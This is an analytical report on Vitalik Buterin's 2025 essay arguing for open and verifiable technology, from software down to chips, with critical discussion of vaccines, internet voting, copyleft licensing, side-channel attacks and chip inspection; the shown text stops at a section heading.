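# Vitalik Buterin's 2025 essay on full-stack openness and verifiability

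## What future does the essay describe, and where did the idea come from?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the essay "The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability" on his website on 24 September 2025. It concerns the technology that people increasingly depend on for their health, money, government and public spaces. Buterin argues that people will stay free only if they can inspect and rebuild this technology, including biotechnology and everything in computers from the software down to the chips.

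Buterin uses "openness" to mean that outsiders can read a design and that its publisher licenses anyone to use it, change it and build on it. Verifiability means that outsiders, ideally ordinary users, can check that a technology does what its maker claims. The full stack is every layer a device depends on. In a fitness watch, for example, the heart-rate app runs on an operating system, which runs on a chip, and a hidden function in the chip can leak the wearer's data even if the app is carefully written. Buterin extends the term to biotechnology, so he wants vaccines and medical tests to be open and verifiable too.

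### Buterin and Ethereum

Buterin was born in Russia in 1994 and moved to Canada at six. He co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* in 2011 and set out the design of Ethereum in a white paper in late 2013. The network started in July 2015. It is a blockchain, a shared ledger kept in full on thousands of computers run by different people and organisations. Besides payments, it runs small programs called smart contracts, which hold and send money according to rules fixed in their code. Anyone can download the history and re-run every transaction from the first entry, so nobody has to rely on a bank to confirm a balance. Roberts (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Buterin began 2026 by calling on the project to fulfil its original mission of building a "world computer" for a freer and more open internet.

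Strangers who distrust each other can check Ethereum for themselves, but they use it through phones and laptops that they cannot check in the same way.

### From techno-optimism to d/acc

The essay grew out of d/acc, a programme Buterin introduced in November 2023, a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto praising technology and markets. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology has enormous benefits and that delay is harmful. But he argued that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right one. As examples, he pointed to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which improved because decades of public concern led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

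D/acc means speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power, rather than those that attack people or concentrate power. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

Buterin bases the programme on a political claim that free institutions survive where defence is easy. He points to Switzerland, which devolves much of its power to its cantons and has mountains to protect it, and to the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia. He contrasts them with the open Eurasian steppe, which is hard to defend. Technology can provide some of the same protection as mountains. If computers are hard to break into, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, there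 is less pressure to police the people who spread a disease.

He applied this to four fields. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, and biological defence includes clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics and fast vaccines. Cyber defence deals with attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as a theft from a digital wallet. Information defence deals with cases where that is less clear, such as misleading posts and some scams. Buterin accepts that the sorting is imprecise. For example, he counts nuclear power as neutral, although nuclear weapons favour attack.

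Little of this was new in principle, as Buterin himself acknowledged. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued for slowing dangerous technologies and hastening those that reduce the dangers, a policy called differential technology development. Buterin added the worry about who ends up in charge. The most useful early commentary was *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* by Michael Nielsen (2023), a researcher at the Astera Institute. Nielsen called Buterin's earlier essay a thoughtful account of what taking that policy seriously would mean. He also objected that Buterin expects the pursuit of profit to steer investment badly but does not specify which changes to markets would correct this.

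In January 2025 Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, reviewed the first year. He counted as progress, among other things, work on open-source vaccines, the use of cryptographic proofs in government identity schemes, and a full day of d/acc talks at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference. He also tested the programme by removing one commitment at a time:

- Without the emphasis on defence, many people hold dangerous tools, and the likely end is a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never leaves.
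- Without decentralisation, everyone's safety rests on a centre that is often the source of the danger. His example is Covid, where he thinks research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic.
- Without acceleration, people forgo large benefits, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

In the same post, Buterin complained that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, from vaccines and anti-ageing medicines to hardware, were proprietary. The September essay starts from this complaint. He thought that being proprietary reduced public trust in the projects and turned a common effort into a competition between teams. He proposed better funding for open projects as public goods, which partly fills the gap that Nielsen had found.

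### What the September essay keeps and what it adds

The September essay keeps Buterin's concern with defence and the spread of power, and most of the fields to which he had applied it, but drops much else. The two earlier pieces discussed superintelligent AI at length and proposed an emergency brake on the world's large computing centres. In the September essay, AI is one topic among several.

The main addition is openness, which Buterin had been emphasizing more over the previous two years. In his 2023 essay, it was mainly a condition for grants. Balvi, which grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall and funded Covid and air-quality research, required its projects to be open source. Buterin also hoped that an open-source movement would lead the development of brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a machine. Yet the same essay listed the trusted chips inside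 phones as an advance in security, without asking that anyone outside the manufacturer be able to examine them. By January 2025 he was describing closed-source norms in biotechnology as a mild form of central control. That April he published an essay defending privacy which, the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias reported, proposed local computation and verifiable hardware as protections against surveillance. In September he turned these separate preferences into a general requirement that every layer, down to the chip, be open to inspection, in medicine and public administration as much as in personal computing.

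### The premise that no society can opt out

Buterin begins by observing that activities people used to carry out in person or on paper have moved onto computers. Private conversation moved first, through email and instant messaging, followed by money and then health, as phones and watches began to record their owners' bodies. Over roughly the next twenty years, he expects government procedures, eventually including voting, to move onto computers too, along with the monitoring of public places for disease and other threats. Brain-computer interfaces come last, and would make thought accessible to a computer network.

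Buterin does not think anyone can avoid this, because the benefits are too large and a society that turns them down will lose first its competitiveness and then its sovereignty to societies that accept them. He made the same argument more generally in the January post, where he wrote that unless some totalitarian power enforces a halt, standing still is unstable because somebody will find a deniable way to move ahead.

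The premise is plausible but too broad. Buterin granted in January that restraint sometimes works, citing European food standards and the record so far on nuclear weapons. Nielsen had gone further, arguing that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies even when whole industries profit from them. His examples include asbestos and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. Those were particular substances, and a country could ban them without falling behind in everything else. Giving up computers in general would do a country far more harm, but some items on Buterin's list are easier to refuse than others. A country could keep paper ballots with little risk to its sovereignty, but it might well suffer if it kept paper banking. Countries can therefore still protect themselves in some areas by refusing the technology, and the case for open technology is strongest in the areas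 where they can't.

### What happens by default

Buterin expects that, if nobody intervenes, large centralized corporations will build and run these systems for their owners' profit. He also expects governments to put backdoors in them, which are hidden ways around the normal security. Most of the world's people will then have no part in making the technology and no way to tell whether it is safe.

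*My techno-optimism* explains why he finds this prospect so much worse than earlier concentrations of power. According to a Chinese proverb, the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even a despot could not watch everyone, and had to rely on local agents who diluted his orders. Transport reduced the distance, and Buterin feared that automated surveillance would also remove the limit on how many people a ruler could watch, so that a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, could control a whole country. He also worried about choke points, the few companies through which most traffic passes. He used email to show how they form without anyone planning it. Email began as an open system, but the need to keep out spam has made it very hard to run one's own mail server, so a handful of providers now dominate it.

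Nielsen said he was puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft are not much worse than they are. They know far more about their users than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet they do not behave like the Stasi. He found the usual explanations, that companies lack the force of a state and that customers can leave, unconvincing in many respects. The companies' behavior is evidence against any claim that central control leads quickly to oppression. It is weaker evidence against Buterin's worry about what central control makes possible, since a company that behaves well today could still be sold to a worse owner or face a government that demands access.

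### The world Buterin asks readers to imagine

Buterin contrasts this default with a future in which people live ordinary lives with different equipment. The central item is a personal device with the computing power of a phone and the security of a hardware wallet, a small gadget that stores the secret keys to digital money and uses them to sign transactions. Its owner could inspect it almost as easily as a mechanical watch.

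Messaging apps on the device encrypt what people write and send it through mixnets, relays that shuffle messages from many users so that an observer cannot easily work out who is talking to whom. The apps have been formally verified, meaning that a computer has checked a mathematical proof that their code meets a stated specification. People keep their savings on a blockchain, or on a server that regularly posts proofs of its correct operation to a blockchain. If they lose the device, they can recover their money through a combination of relatives, friends, institutions and other devices that they chose in advance. Buterin had already praised such "social recovery" wallets in 2023 as a way to protect assets without relying too heavily on a central intermediary.

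In the future the essay describes, an AI assistant runs on the user's own device, using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It suggests actions, completes routine tasks and warns the user of likely errors and false information. Wearable trackers record health around the clock, and their open designs let wearers access their data and confirm that nobody else is receiving it. Open alternatives to satellite networks such as Starlink keep people connected without making them depend on one or two companies.

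The essay also describes politics and public space. Citizens set goals through mixtures of elections, sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot) and quadratic voting, and experts compete to propose the means. In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on one question uses *n*² credits, so one vote uses one credit, two use four and three use nine. This lets people express how much they care, but each extra vote on a question uses more credits than the last. Whatever the method, voters can confirm that the system applies the rules as they understand them. Sensors in public places measure carbon dioxide and air quality and look for airborne disease. Although he defends privacy, Buterin also allows for surveillance cameras and defensive drones. He does so on the condition that all this equipment is open and verifiable, and that the law lets members of the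 public pick units at random and take them apart.

### Retro-futurism

Buterin calls the future he describes retro-futurist. It combines better medicine, better collective decisions and stronger protection against threats with a relationship to tools that he thinks people took for granted around 1900. A person could then open up most everyday machines, see how they worked and alter them. By contrast, the owner of a sealed phone that runs only approved software can at best write apps for it. Buterin wants people to be able to take part at any layer of a technology, including the lowest.

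The essay describes a better world and the technologies needed to reach it, rather than a forecast. Its premise has a loose horizon of twenty years, but it gives the better world no date, no probability and no sequence of events leading up to it. Buterin's January post does set out a sequence of events. It opens in 2042, with prediction markets giving a 60% chance that a new virus will cause at least 10,000 cases. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that detects it, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Two months later the outbreak is over, because 60% of people wore masks when the tester beeped and stayed at home when they tested positive. That scenario is specific enough to check with arithmetic. If those people passed on no infections, transmission would fall by 60%, which is enough to end an outbreak in which each carrier would otherwise infect fewer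 than 2.5 others.

The future described in the September essay cannot be checked this way, and it would not be refuted if events failed to happen by a certain date. Readers can still ask whether engineers could build the technologies it lists, and whether people who had them would be freer. In 2023, Nielsen suspected that many idyllic images of future cities and space stations break basic rules of economics or human psychology, so nobody could live in the places they show. The economic doubt is more pressing for Buterin's world, because companies now earn a great deal from devices that their customers cannot open.

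## Why does he say technology must be both open and verifiable?

Companies have good commercial reasons to sell devices that nobody else can open, so Buterin has to show what their customers and whole countries lose as a result. He makes one argument about power, which mostly supports openness, and another about trust, which mostly supports verifiability.

Buterin's argument about power is that countries gain much more from producing a new technology than from consuming it. Those that only consume it often depend on an API, an interface that lets outside programs use a company's system. He thinks that schemes to give everyone equal access to APIs pass on a small part of the benefit and fail in abnormal circumstances. The company or its government can also withdraw access. In 2019, for example, American trade restrictions cut new phones made by the Chinese company Huawei off from Google's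 apps. Nobody can withdraw a published design in the same way, because anyone with a copy and a free licence can keep building from it.

Buterin's argument about trust starts with the damage a backdoor or security failure would do once people depend on a technology for nearly everything. He adds that suspicion alone is harmful, because people who can't check a product accept it only if it comes from their own side.

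He calls openness and verifiability intertwined, but a product can have one without the other. From 2010, Huawei ran a centre in Britain where security-cleared staff examined the company's code, although nobody had permission to reuse it. In 2018 and 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors could not confirm that the equipment ran the code they had read. The inspections gave even less assurance to countries that did not trust the British inspectors.

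### Common knowledge of security

Buterin accepts that a closed product can be secure. Airliners are full of proprietary technology, and flying is very safe. But he thinks a closed product cannot provide common knowledge of security, which means that parties who distrust each other all know that a system is secure and know that the others know it. Elections need this because if two parties each privately accept a count but expect the other to reject it, both have reason to prepare for a fight.

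Aviation fits Buterin's argument less well than he allows, because rival countries fly each other's aircraft. They can do so because crashes are public and outside investigators examine them. This trust can weaken, as it did after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. China's regulator grounded the plane two days before the American regulator did, and Chinese airlines returned it to service about two years after American ones. Still, rivals can come to trust closed products if failures are visible, so Buterin's claim is strongest for failures that can stay hidden, such as a copied medical record or an altered vote.

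### Vaccines and epidemics

Covid is his main example of unequal access to production. He writes that richer countries got the best vaccines in 2021 while others got worse ones in 2022 or 2023, because only a few places could run the expensive proprietary processes. These dates oversimplify, since many poorer countries received some doses in 2021, but the inequality was real. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 and delivered about half. One reason was that India restricted exports during its own outbreak, which interrupted supplies from the scheme's largest manufacturer. That manufacturer already had a licence to make the AstraZeneca vaccine, so the problem here was that production was concentrated in one country. Open designs would help only if other countries also had factories and trained staff.

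Buterin also complains that officials presented the vaccines as risk-free, which was untrue and fed mistrust. He points to PopVax, an Indian vaccine developer funded by Balvi, as an alternative. He says its vaccines are cheaper to develop and its process is much more open, which makes it easier for outsiders to analyse safety and effectiveness. Most people would still need experts to read the trial data, but they could choose ones who did not work for the manufacturer or the government.

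The essay also asks for many more health sensors because speed matters in an epidemic. Buterin writes that if the average infected person learns of the infection and isolates within an hour, there is "up to 72x less spread" than if that person infects others for three days. The figure follows if a carrier infects people at a constant rate until isolating, since three days is 72 times as long as one hour.

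This estimate assumes that infectiousness is constant and that a test detects it as soon as it begins. If detection takes a day and isolation another hour, *T* is 25 and the reduction is about 2.9-fold. Incomplete compliance has a similar effect. If 60% of carriers, the share Buterin used in his January scenario, isolate within the hour and the rest carry on as usual for three days, spread falls about 2.4-fold. Assuming constant infectiousness can also make the estimate too low, because carriers who become more infectious over the three days infect fewer people in the first hour than the formula implies.

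Fast detection would be useful even if it reduced infections by much less than a factor of 72. If a carrier would otherwise infect three people in three days, isolating them after 24 hours reduces that to one on the same assumptions, and isolating them any sooner makes the outbreak shrink. But even detection within a day requires many sensors sending real-time data from bodies and buildings, and people have good reason to refuse them unless they can check where the data goes.

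### Signatures, breath tests and votes

Buterin gives the example of a legal form he had to sign while abroad. Printing it, signing it and sending it by courier took half an hour and cost $119. The same day, he signed an Ethereum transaction in five seconds for ten cents. The comparison explains why digital procedures replace paper, but it does not favour open systems over closed ones. Buterin mentions a national electronic signature service that he had not set up, and a proprietary service would also have saved him the courier. Openness matters because a thief who obtains the signing key can also sign in five seconds, so the owner needs to know that the device holding the key is secure.

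His example of common knowledge in the courts comes from Massachusetts. A judge there had ordered the state police's Office of Alcohol Testing to hand over all its calibration worksheets for a breathalyser, the Alcotest 9510. According to the 2023 ruling of the state's highest court, *Commonwealth v. Lindsey A. Hallinan*, the office produced 1,976 worksheets, 11 of which recorded failures, and intentionally withheld 432 more failed worksheets. Including those raises the share of failures from 0.6% to 18%. The office retested devices and sent those that failed again for repair, so a failed worksheet did not mean that police had used a faulty device. But about 27,000 defendants had lost the chance to challenge the evidence properly. The court presumed serious government misconduct in all their cases and excluded the breath results from any retrial. Defendants who had pleaded guilty must still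 show a reasonable probability that they would have acted differently had they known of the misconduct.

The ruling supports Buterin's point that courts have to be seen to be fair, but it is much weaker evidence for open-source devices, because outsiders needed to verify an institution's conduct. Silvia (2023) recounts in *Breath Test Litigation Update* that a judge found that the Alcotest 9510 itself gave scientifically reliable results. Earlier defendants had attacked the previous model's source code, and the courts eventually found that model reliable too. The faults were the office's unwritten calibration methods and its concealment of records, and publishing the device's code would have exposed neither. A freedom of information request helped reveal the missing worksheets, and the remedies included wider access to the office's records through an online portal.

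Buterin also cites a critical study of Estonia, which introduced national internet voting in 2005, as a reason to take distrust of electronic voting seriously. For *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014), Halderman, Hursti and colleagues observed the October 2013 local elections, in which 21% of voters cast their ballots online. They saw staff prepare the voting program for voters' computers on a machine with a shortcut to a gambling site, and move the official results on a worker's personal USB stick. They then rebuilt the system in a laboratory and wrote malware that silently changed votes on the voter's computer, despite a smartcard and a phone app for checking the vote, and other malware that changed votes on the counting server.

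Estonian officials had published most of the server code for their online voting system, and Halderman and colleagues used it extensively. The voters' program and some code that ran on every server remained secret. The researchers called the transparency measures a good start but insufficient to establish that a result was right, and traced the weakness to a design that relied on trusting voters' computers, the servers and the staff. Partial openness had therefore helped outsiders find faults without letting them confirm a count. The electoral commission replied that it regularly updated the system and had held public test votes, according to *IT experts urge E-stonia to drop Internet voting* (2014). Estonians have kept using the system, casting 270,818 of 594,117 votes (46%) online in the October 2025 local elections, according to Valimised.ee, the country's official elections site.

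### Copyleft and Huawei's operating system

Whether a published design can end up inside a closed product depends on its licence. Permissive licences let anyone reuse a work with few conditions. Copyleft licences require people who distribute something built from the work to share the result on the same terms. Buterin long preferred permissive licences because they deter fewer companies and he dislikes copyright. He changed his mind in a July 2025 post, and CryptoSlate explained his reasons in *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies*.

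One reason is that large companies now routinely use and publish open-source software, so a duty to share is less likely to drive them away. Another is that the cryptocurrency business has become more "competitive and mercenary" (quoted in The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing*, 2025), and fewer people share their code out of goodwill. Copyleft gives them a selfish reason to share, because they can build on the pool of copyleft code only if they open their own work.

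His remaining reason is economic and comes from the economist Glen Weyl. In some industries, doubling a company's resources more than doubles its output. Suppose output equals resources raised to the power 1.5, and two companies reinvest everything. A company that starts with twice its rival's resources has 2.8 times as much after one round and 4.8 times after two. Strict property rights let the leading company keep the whole advantage, while copyleft makes it share some of what it learns. Buterin thinks copyleft spreads technology more neutrally than government rules that force companies to transfer it, though he still thinks permissive licences are useful when the aim is for everyone to adopt something.

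Copyleft also has gaps. The GPL, the most common copyleft license, does not require a company to publish its changes if it runs the modified code only on its own servers. Enforcement also depends on courts that uphold copyright, so copyleft is a weak restraint on a rival state.

Huawei's open operating system, another of the essay's examples, tests whether openness can overcome distrust of a manufacturer. After losing Google's apps, Huawei launched HarmonyOS and gave the underlying code to a Chinese foundation, which publishes it as OpenHarmony. Many Western governments distrust Huawei, but any of them could read that code and build a system from it without relying on the company's good faith. They would have much less reason to trust a Huawei phone from a shop, because OpenHarmony's permissive licence lets Huawei add closed parts and a buyer can't easily confirm which code the phone runs.

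### Unread code and better-informed attackers

Openness lets people inspect a technology, but they may never do so. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers, sat for two years in OpenSSL, open code that much of the web relied on, before researchers disclosed it in 2014. Buterin (2021) answered this kind of objection in *Blockchain voting is overrated among uninformed people but underrated among informed people*. He conceded that more than 99.99% of voters could not write their own program to check an election, but thought it enough in practice if thousands of independent experts could. This answer works well for code, because one expert who finds a flaw can warn everybody, but less well for checks that only the user can make, such as whether a recorded vote matches the voter's choice.

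Openness also informs attackers. In September 2026, *Entries Tagged "voting"* on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog described someone giving an AI coding agent a paper about a known vulnerability, along with early-voting lists and a file of every ballot cast. Officials release the ballot file on request so that outsiders can verify results. But secrecy may not offer much protection. Estonian officials withheld the source code of the voters' program for fear that criminals would distribute a malicious copy, yet Halderman and colleagues wrote working malware without it. The secrecy had mainly kept the public from reviewing the code.

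### What is the voter's own device running?

Election-security researchers object that even well-studied open code does not let voters check what their own phones are doing. In 2017 Bishop, Stark and colleagues wrote that open-source systems would not by themselves provide any assurance that voting computers work as they should. One contributor was Joseph Kiniry of Free & Fair, the company that released VoteSecure in November 2025. VoteSecure is open-source code meant to serve as the core of future internet voting systems. The Mobile Voting Foundation, run by Bradley Tusk, sponsored it and declared secure mobile voting within reach.

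The computer scientist Andrew Appel disagreed in Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025). VoteSecure lets voters check their ballots, but malware on a phone can change the vote and make the checking app report that nothing is wrong. In their own threat analysis, the developers marked hacking of a voter's device "Out of Scope". Checking on a second device would be safer, but few people would bother, since 93% of voters in polling places where a touchscreen prints the ballot do not read the printout carefully enough to notice a changed vote. Tusk replied that malware is a risk in everything people do online and that polling places and postal votes go wrong too. Appel answered that those failures are usually local and recoverable, whereas one remote attacker could alter votes invisibly on a huge scale.

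In Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (January 2026), 21 computer scientists, including Appel, Schneier and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, extended the criticism to every known internet voting system. Their most damaging point for Buterin is that a voter who catches the system cheating cannot prove it, so one person's knowledge of a fault never becomes common knowledge. Officials cannot cancel an election whenever some voters say they were cheated, because anyone could then wreck a vote by lying.

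Buterin replied in 2021 that computer security had slowly improved and that trusted chips could isolate a simple voting program from the rest of a phone. In the September essay he goes further and asks that users be able to check the whole device, including the chip. That would answer the malware problem if engineers could achieve it, and Estonia's experience suggests that he is right to insist on checking every layer. In 2025 its electoral committee narrowly voted against introducing phone voting that autumn. *Estonia's mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns* (2025), from Baltic News, attributes the decision to worries about auditing. In a case before the Supreme Court of Estonia, the committee argued that voters cannot independently verify an app downloaded from Google's or Apple's store.

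A trustworthy phone wouldn't prevent vote-selling. Voters need to check their own votes without being able to prove to a buyer how they voted. Buterin described a system called MACI that lets a voter secretly replace the key used to sign votes. The voter can then show a buyer a vote signed with the old key, but the server will silently reject that vote. The server has to publish a mathematical proof that it counted correctly, so it can't falsify the result, but it could reveal how people voted. Even with a trustworthy phone and MACI, officials would have no way to settle a dispute with a voter who says the phone didn't cast the vote they chose.

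### Digital guard dogs

Buterin expects drone warfare to make high-tech security in public places unavoidable, because a country that cannot stop attacks from outside cannot protect freedom at home. He wants cameras and sensors to act as "digital guard dogs" that provably release only limited data in limited situations and delete everything else. He also wants the law to allow random inspections, which he suggests university computer science clubs could carry out as an exercise.

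However, openness and verifiability do not by themselves prevent surveillance. A government could publish the code of a camera network that follows every pedestrian, and inspectors would confirm that it works as described. Legislators still have to decide what counts as an alarm, who receives it, and whether the operator may change the software after an inspection. Buterin's proposal includes a legal right to inspect, but that right helps people enforce limits that a legislature has already set.

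Random inspection would be quite effective against widespread cheating. If an operator has tampered with 1% of cameras and inspectors can recognise the tampering, 300 inspections have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one altered camera. Random inspection does little to protect a person whom the authorities single out. If they alter one camera among 10,000, the same 300 inspections have a 3% chance of finding it.

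## What would have to be built, and how far has it got?

Random inspection is only useful if inspectors can recognise tampering, which is very hard to do inside a chip. The technologies Buterin wants built therefore range from cryptography to ways of examining silicon.

### The technologies on the list

Buterin wants cryptography that computes on hidden data. A zero-knowledge proof lets people show that a statement is true, for example that they are over 18, without revealing the data behind it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, and obfuscation would let people run a program without seeing how it works. Ethereum applications already use zero-knowledge proofs every day, but general-purpose obfuscation was far too slow for practical use when he wrote.

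He also asks for user-level security, which means users can understand and check an application's guarantees. Browsers, operating systems and AI models on the user's own device would examine each application and warn about its risks. Formal verification would prove that the code meets its guarantees, and Ethereum developers have begun applying it to the programs that generate zero-knowledge proofs. He mentions GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android, as an open operating system. It runs on Google's Pixel phones, so its users still depend on chips they can't examine.

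The rest of the list is physical: open chips, open tools for designing them, ways to inspect finished chips, and cheap sensors for air quality and disease. Open design tools matter because inspectors don't know what a finished chip should look like if a closed program generated its layout.

### A slow computer for high-security uses

In the near term, Buterin aims for a complete stack that is slow but checkable, for uses where security matters more than speed, such as hardware wallets and smart locks. He does not expect to replace every computer soon. He concedes that openness reduces speed and that companies find it harder to charge for designs they publish.

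Designers can publish a chip down to its transistors only if the factory lets them publish its process design kit, which contains the rules and ready-made components for its manufacturing process. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer in Singapore, wrote on his blog, bunniestudios, that factories allowed this at the time only for old processes of roughly 90 to 180 nanometres. Factories with a 22-nanometre process required designers to keep the kit secret. Chips made with the old processes, he wrote, had too little memory to serve as complete security chips and were too slow for some newer cryptography.

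A reader objected that designers could make the old kind of chip bigger, since a full set of masks for a 180-nanometre process costs less than $90,000. Huang replied that the price of each chip rises with its area. He bet that 99.99% of users would prefer a completely closed $5 chip from a reputable company to a fully checkable one at $200.

In "A shallow dive into open-source chip design", published on 26 November 2026, Buterin suggests that secure chips may be about ten times less efficient. If the whole loss fell on speed, a hardware wallet that signs in a hundredth of a second would take a tenth of a second, which its owner would hardly notice. An AI assistant that writes 20 words a second would write only two. The near-term target therefore falls well short of the phone-strength personal device Buterin imagined, unless a faster and less trusted chip handles the demanding computation.

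### From source code to silicon

According to Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Details Open-Source Chip Design Stack* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the November essay follows a small circuit that multiplies two eight-bit numbers (each between 0 and 255) through the open design tools. A designer describes the circuit in a language such as Verilog, which resembles software but specifies how signals move through a circuit. The open program Yosys turns this description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. One common gate, the OR-AND-INVERT cell, has three inputs in its simplest form. It outputs 0 only if the third input and at least one of the other two are 1.

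Another open program, OpenROAD, then places the gates and draws the wires. It produces a layout file, which van Driel and Post describe in *Reverse engineering an ASIC* as a collection of polygons on numbered layers. Only the process design kit specifies which layers are metal and which are silicon. The factory uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a wafer. Buterin chose a 180-nanometre process that GlobalFoundries runs in Singapore.

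An attacker could interfere at any of these steps, and the later ones are harder to check:

| Step | What an attacker could do | How others could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Add a backdoor or weaken the random numbers | Read the published code |
| Gate list | Doctor the design tool so that it adds gates | Prove that the gates and the code are equivalent |
| Layout | Put circuits in unused space or reroute a wire | Work back from the layout to the gates and compare |
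| Masks | Edit the shapes at the factory | Compare a finished chip with the layout |
| Silicon | Change the chemical treatment of a few transistors | Run electrical tests, since images would look normal |
| Packaging and delivery | Substitute another chip | Examine the chip inside the finished device |

Buyers can't rely on testing the finished chip, because an attacker could make a multiplier give a wrong answer, or unlock a hidden function, for just one pair of inputs. The eight-bit multiplier has 65,536 possible pairs, so a computer can try them all. A 32-bit multiplier has 2⁶⁴, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

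### Secrets that leak from a working chip

Even a chip that matches its design perfectly can leak secrets through side channels, which are physical effects such as timing, power use and radio emissions. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab demonstrated a serious example, EUCLEAK, in September 2024. It affected security chips made by Infineon, including those in YubiKey 5 devices, which people use to log in to their accounts.

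These chips sign messages with a private key *d*. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k* and combines it with *h*, a numerical fingerprint of the message. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

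*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*

To compute *k*⁻¹, Infineon's code used a version of Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions that takes longer for some numbers than for others. Roche opened a device, held a probe near the chip and used its radio emissions to time the calculation and recover *k*. The equipment cost about $11,000, and an attacker needed the device for only a few minutes. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security certifications. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced the code in new devices but could not update the old ones.

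Publishing the code would have given outsiders a chance to find the flaw sooner. Huang's newest chip, the Baochip-1x, offers some evidence for this. In the comments under bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, a reader of the published design said that one encryption circuit used a form of protection that researchers had shown in 2005 to be leaky. Huang, who had not designed that circuit, thought the reader was probably right. Nobody in the exchange had demonstrated an attack, but the reader raised the question while the chip was still in early production.

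Certification can work against this kind of scrutiny. Huang writes that evaluators rate a flaw as more serious if public source code makes it easier to find, so open chips tend to get worse scores. Banks and governments buy certified chips, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep designs closed.

Side channels are still a minor danger for most people. Huang ranks them well below user mistakes, badly designed protocols and ordinary software bugs, many of which attackers can exploit remotely.

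### Looking inside a finished chip

*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) compares the available methods of inspecting a chip's silicon for deliberate changes. A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors, but the examiner first has to strip away the metal above them, which destroys the chip. The method therefore shows only what was in the chips examined, and buyers have to assume that their own are the same.

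Ordinary X-rays leave the chip intact and show its size and the wires attached to it, but little of its circuitry. X-ray ptychography can map the transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs a light source the size of a building, such as the Swiss Light Source, and few exist. An owner who sends a chip there also has to trust everyone who handles it on the way back.

Huang's own method relies on silicon becoming transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of roughly 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can faintly detect that light without their infrared filter. Huang shines an infrared lamp through the bare back of a chip on its circuit board and photographs the reflection from the lowest layer of metal. This works only with packages that leave the back of the chip exposed, but these are common in mobile devices.

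The images show blocks of memory and other large components, but not the smallest ones. In one example, each pixel covers about 1.67 micrometres, while a logic gate made in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. If gate height scales with the process, a gate made at 180 nanometres would be about 5 micrometres tall, or three pixels. Chips made with older processes would therefore be easier to inspect, though slower.

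Even coarse images can rule out some attacks. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* describes a chip with a hidden memory of a few kilobytes that responds only to a secret sequence of words. Software would be very unlikely to find this memory, and it would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use. But an infrared image can put an upper limit on how much memory the chip contains.

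For smaller changes, Huang proposes combining infrared images with self-tests. The chip would mix the results of its normal operation into a checksum, which a small malicious change would disturb. An attacker could add circuits to fake the right checksum, but these should be large enough to show up in the image. Huang bases this on a rough calculation rather than a trial against real attackers. He also describes attacks that change only a transistor's doping, the impurities that control how it conducts. Electron microscopes, ptychography and infrared images would all miss these attacks, so only the self-tests could catch them.

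Buterin suggests a simpler check that people could do with a phone. Tiny manufacturing differences give each chip slightly different electrical properties, and a circuit called a physically unclonable function can turn these into a secret key. The manufacturer records the matching public key, and the buyer's phone requests a signature from the chip. A valid signature indicates that the chip is the one the manufacturer registered, but the manufacturer could have registered a chip with a backdoor.

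Buterin would therefore combine identity keys with destructive sampling. Auditors would pose as ordinary customers, buy devices and take them apart, and other buyers could use the key to check whether their own device came from a tested batch. If a share *p* of devices is faulty and auditors test *n* devices, the chance of missing every faulty one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As with the street cameras, sampling is much better at detecting widespread tampering than rare tampering. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty device, auditors need about 3/*p* tests when *p* is small. If one device in 10,000 is faulty, they would have to destroy about 30,000.

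### Implants in genuine hardware wallets

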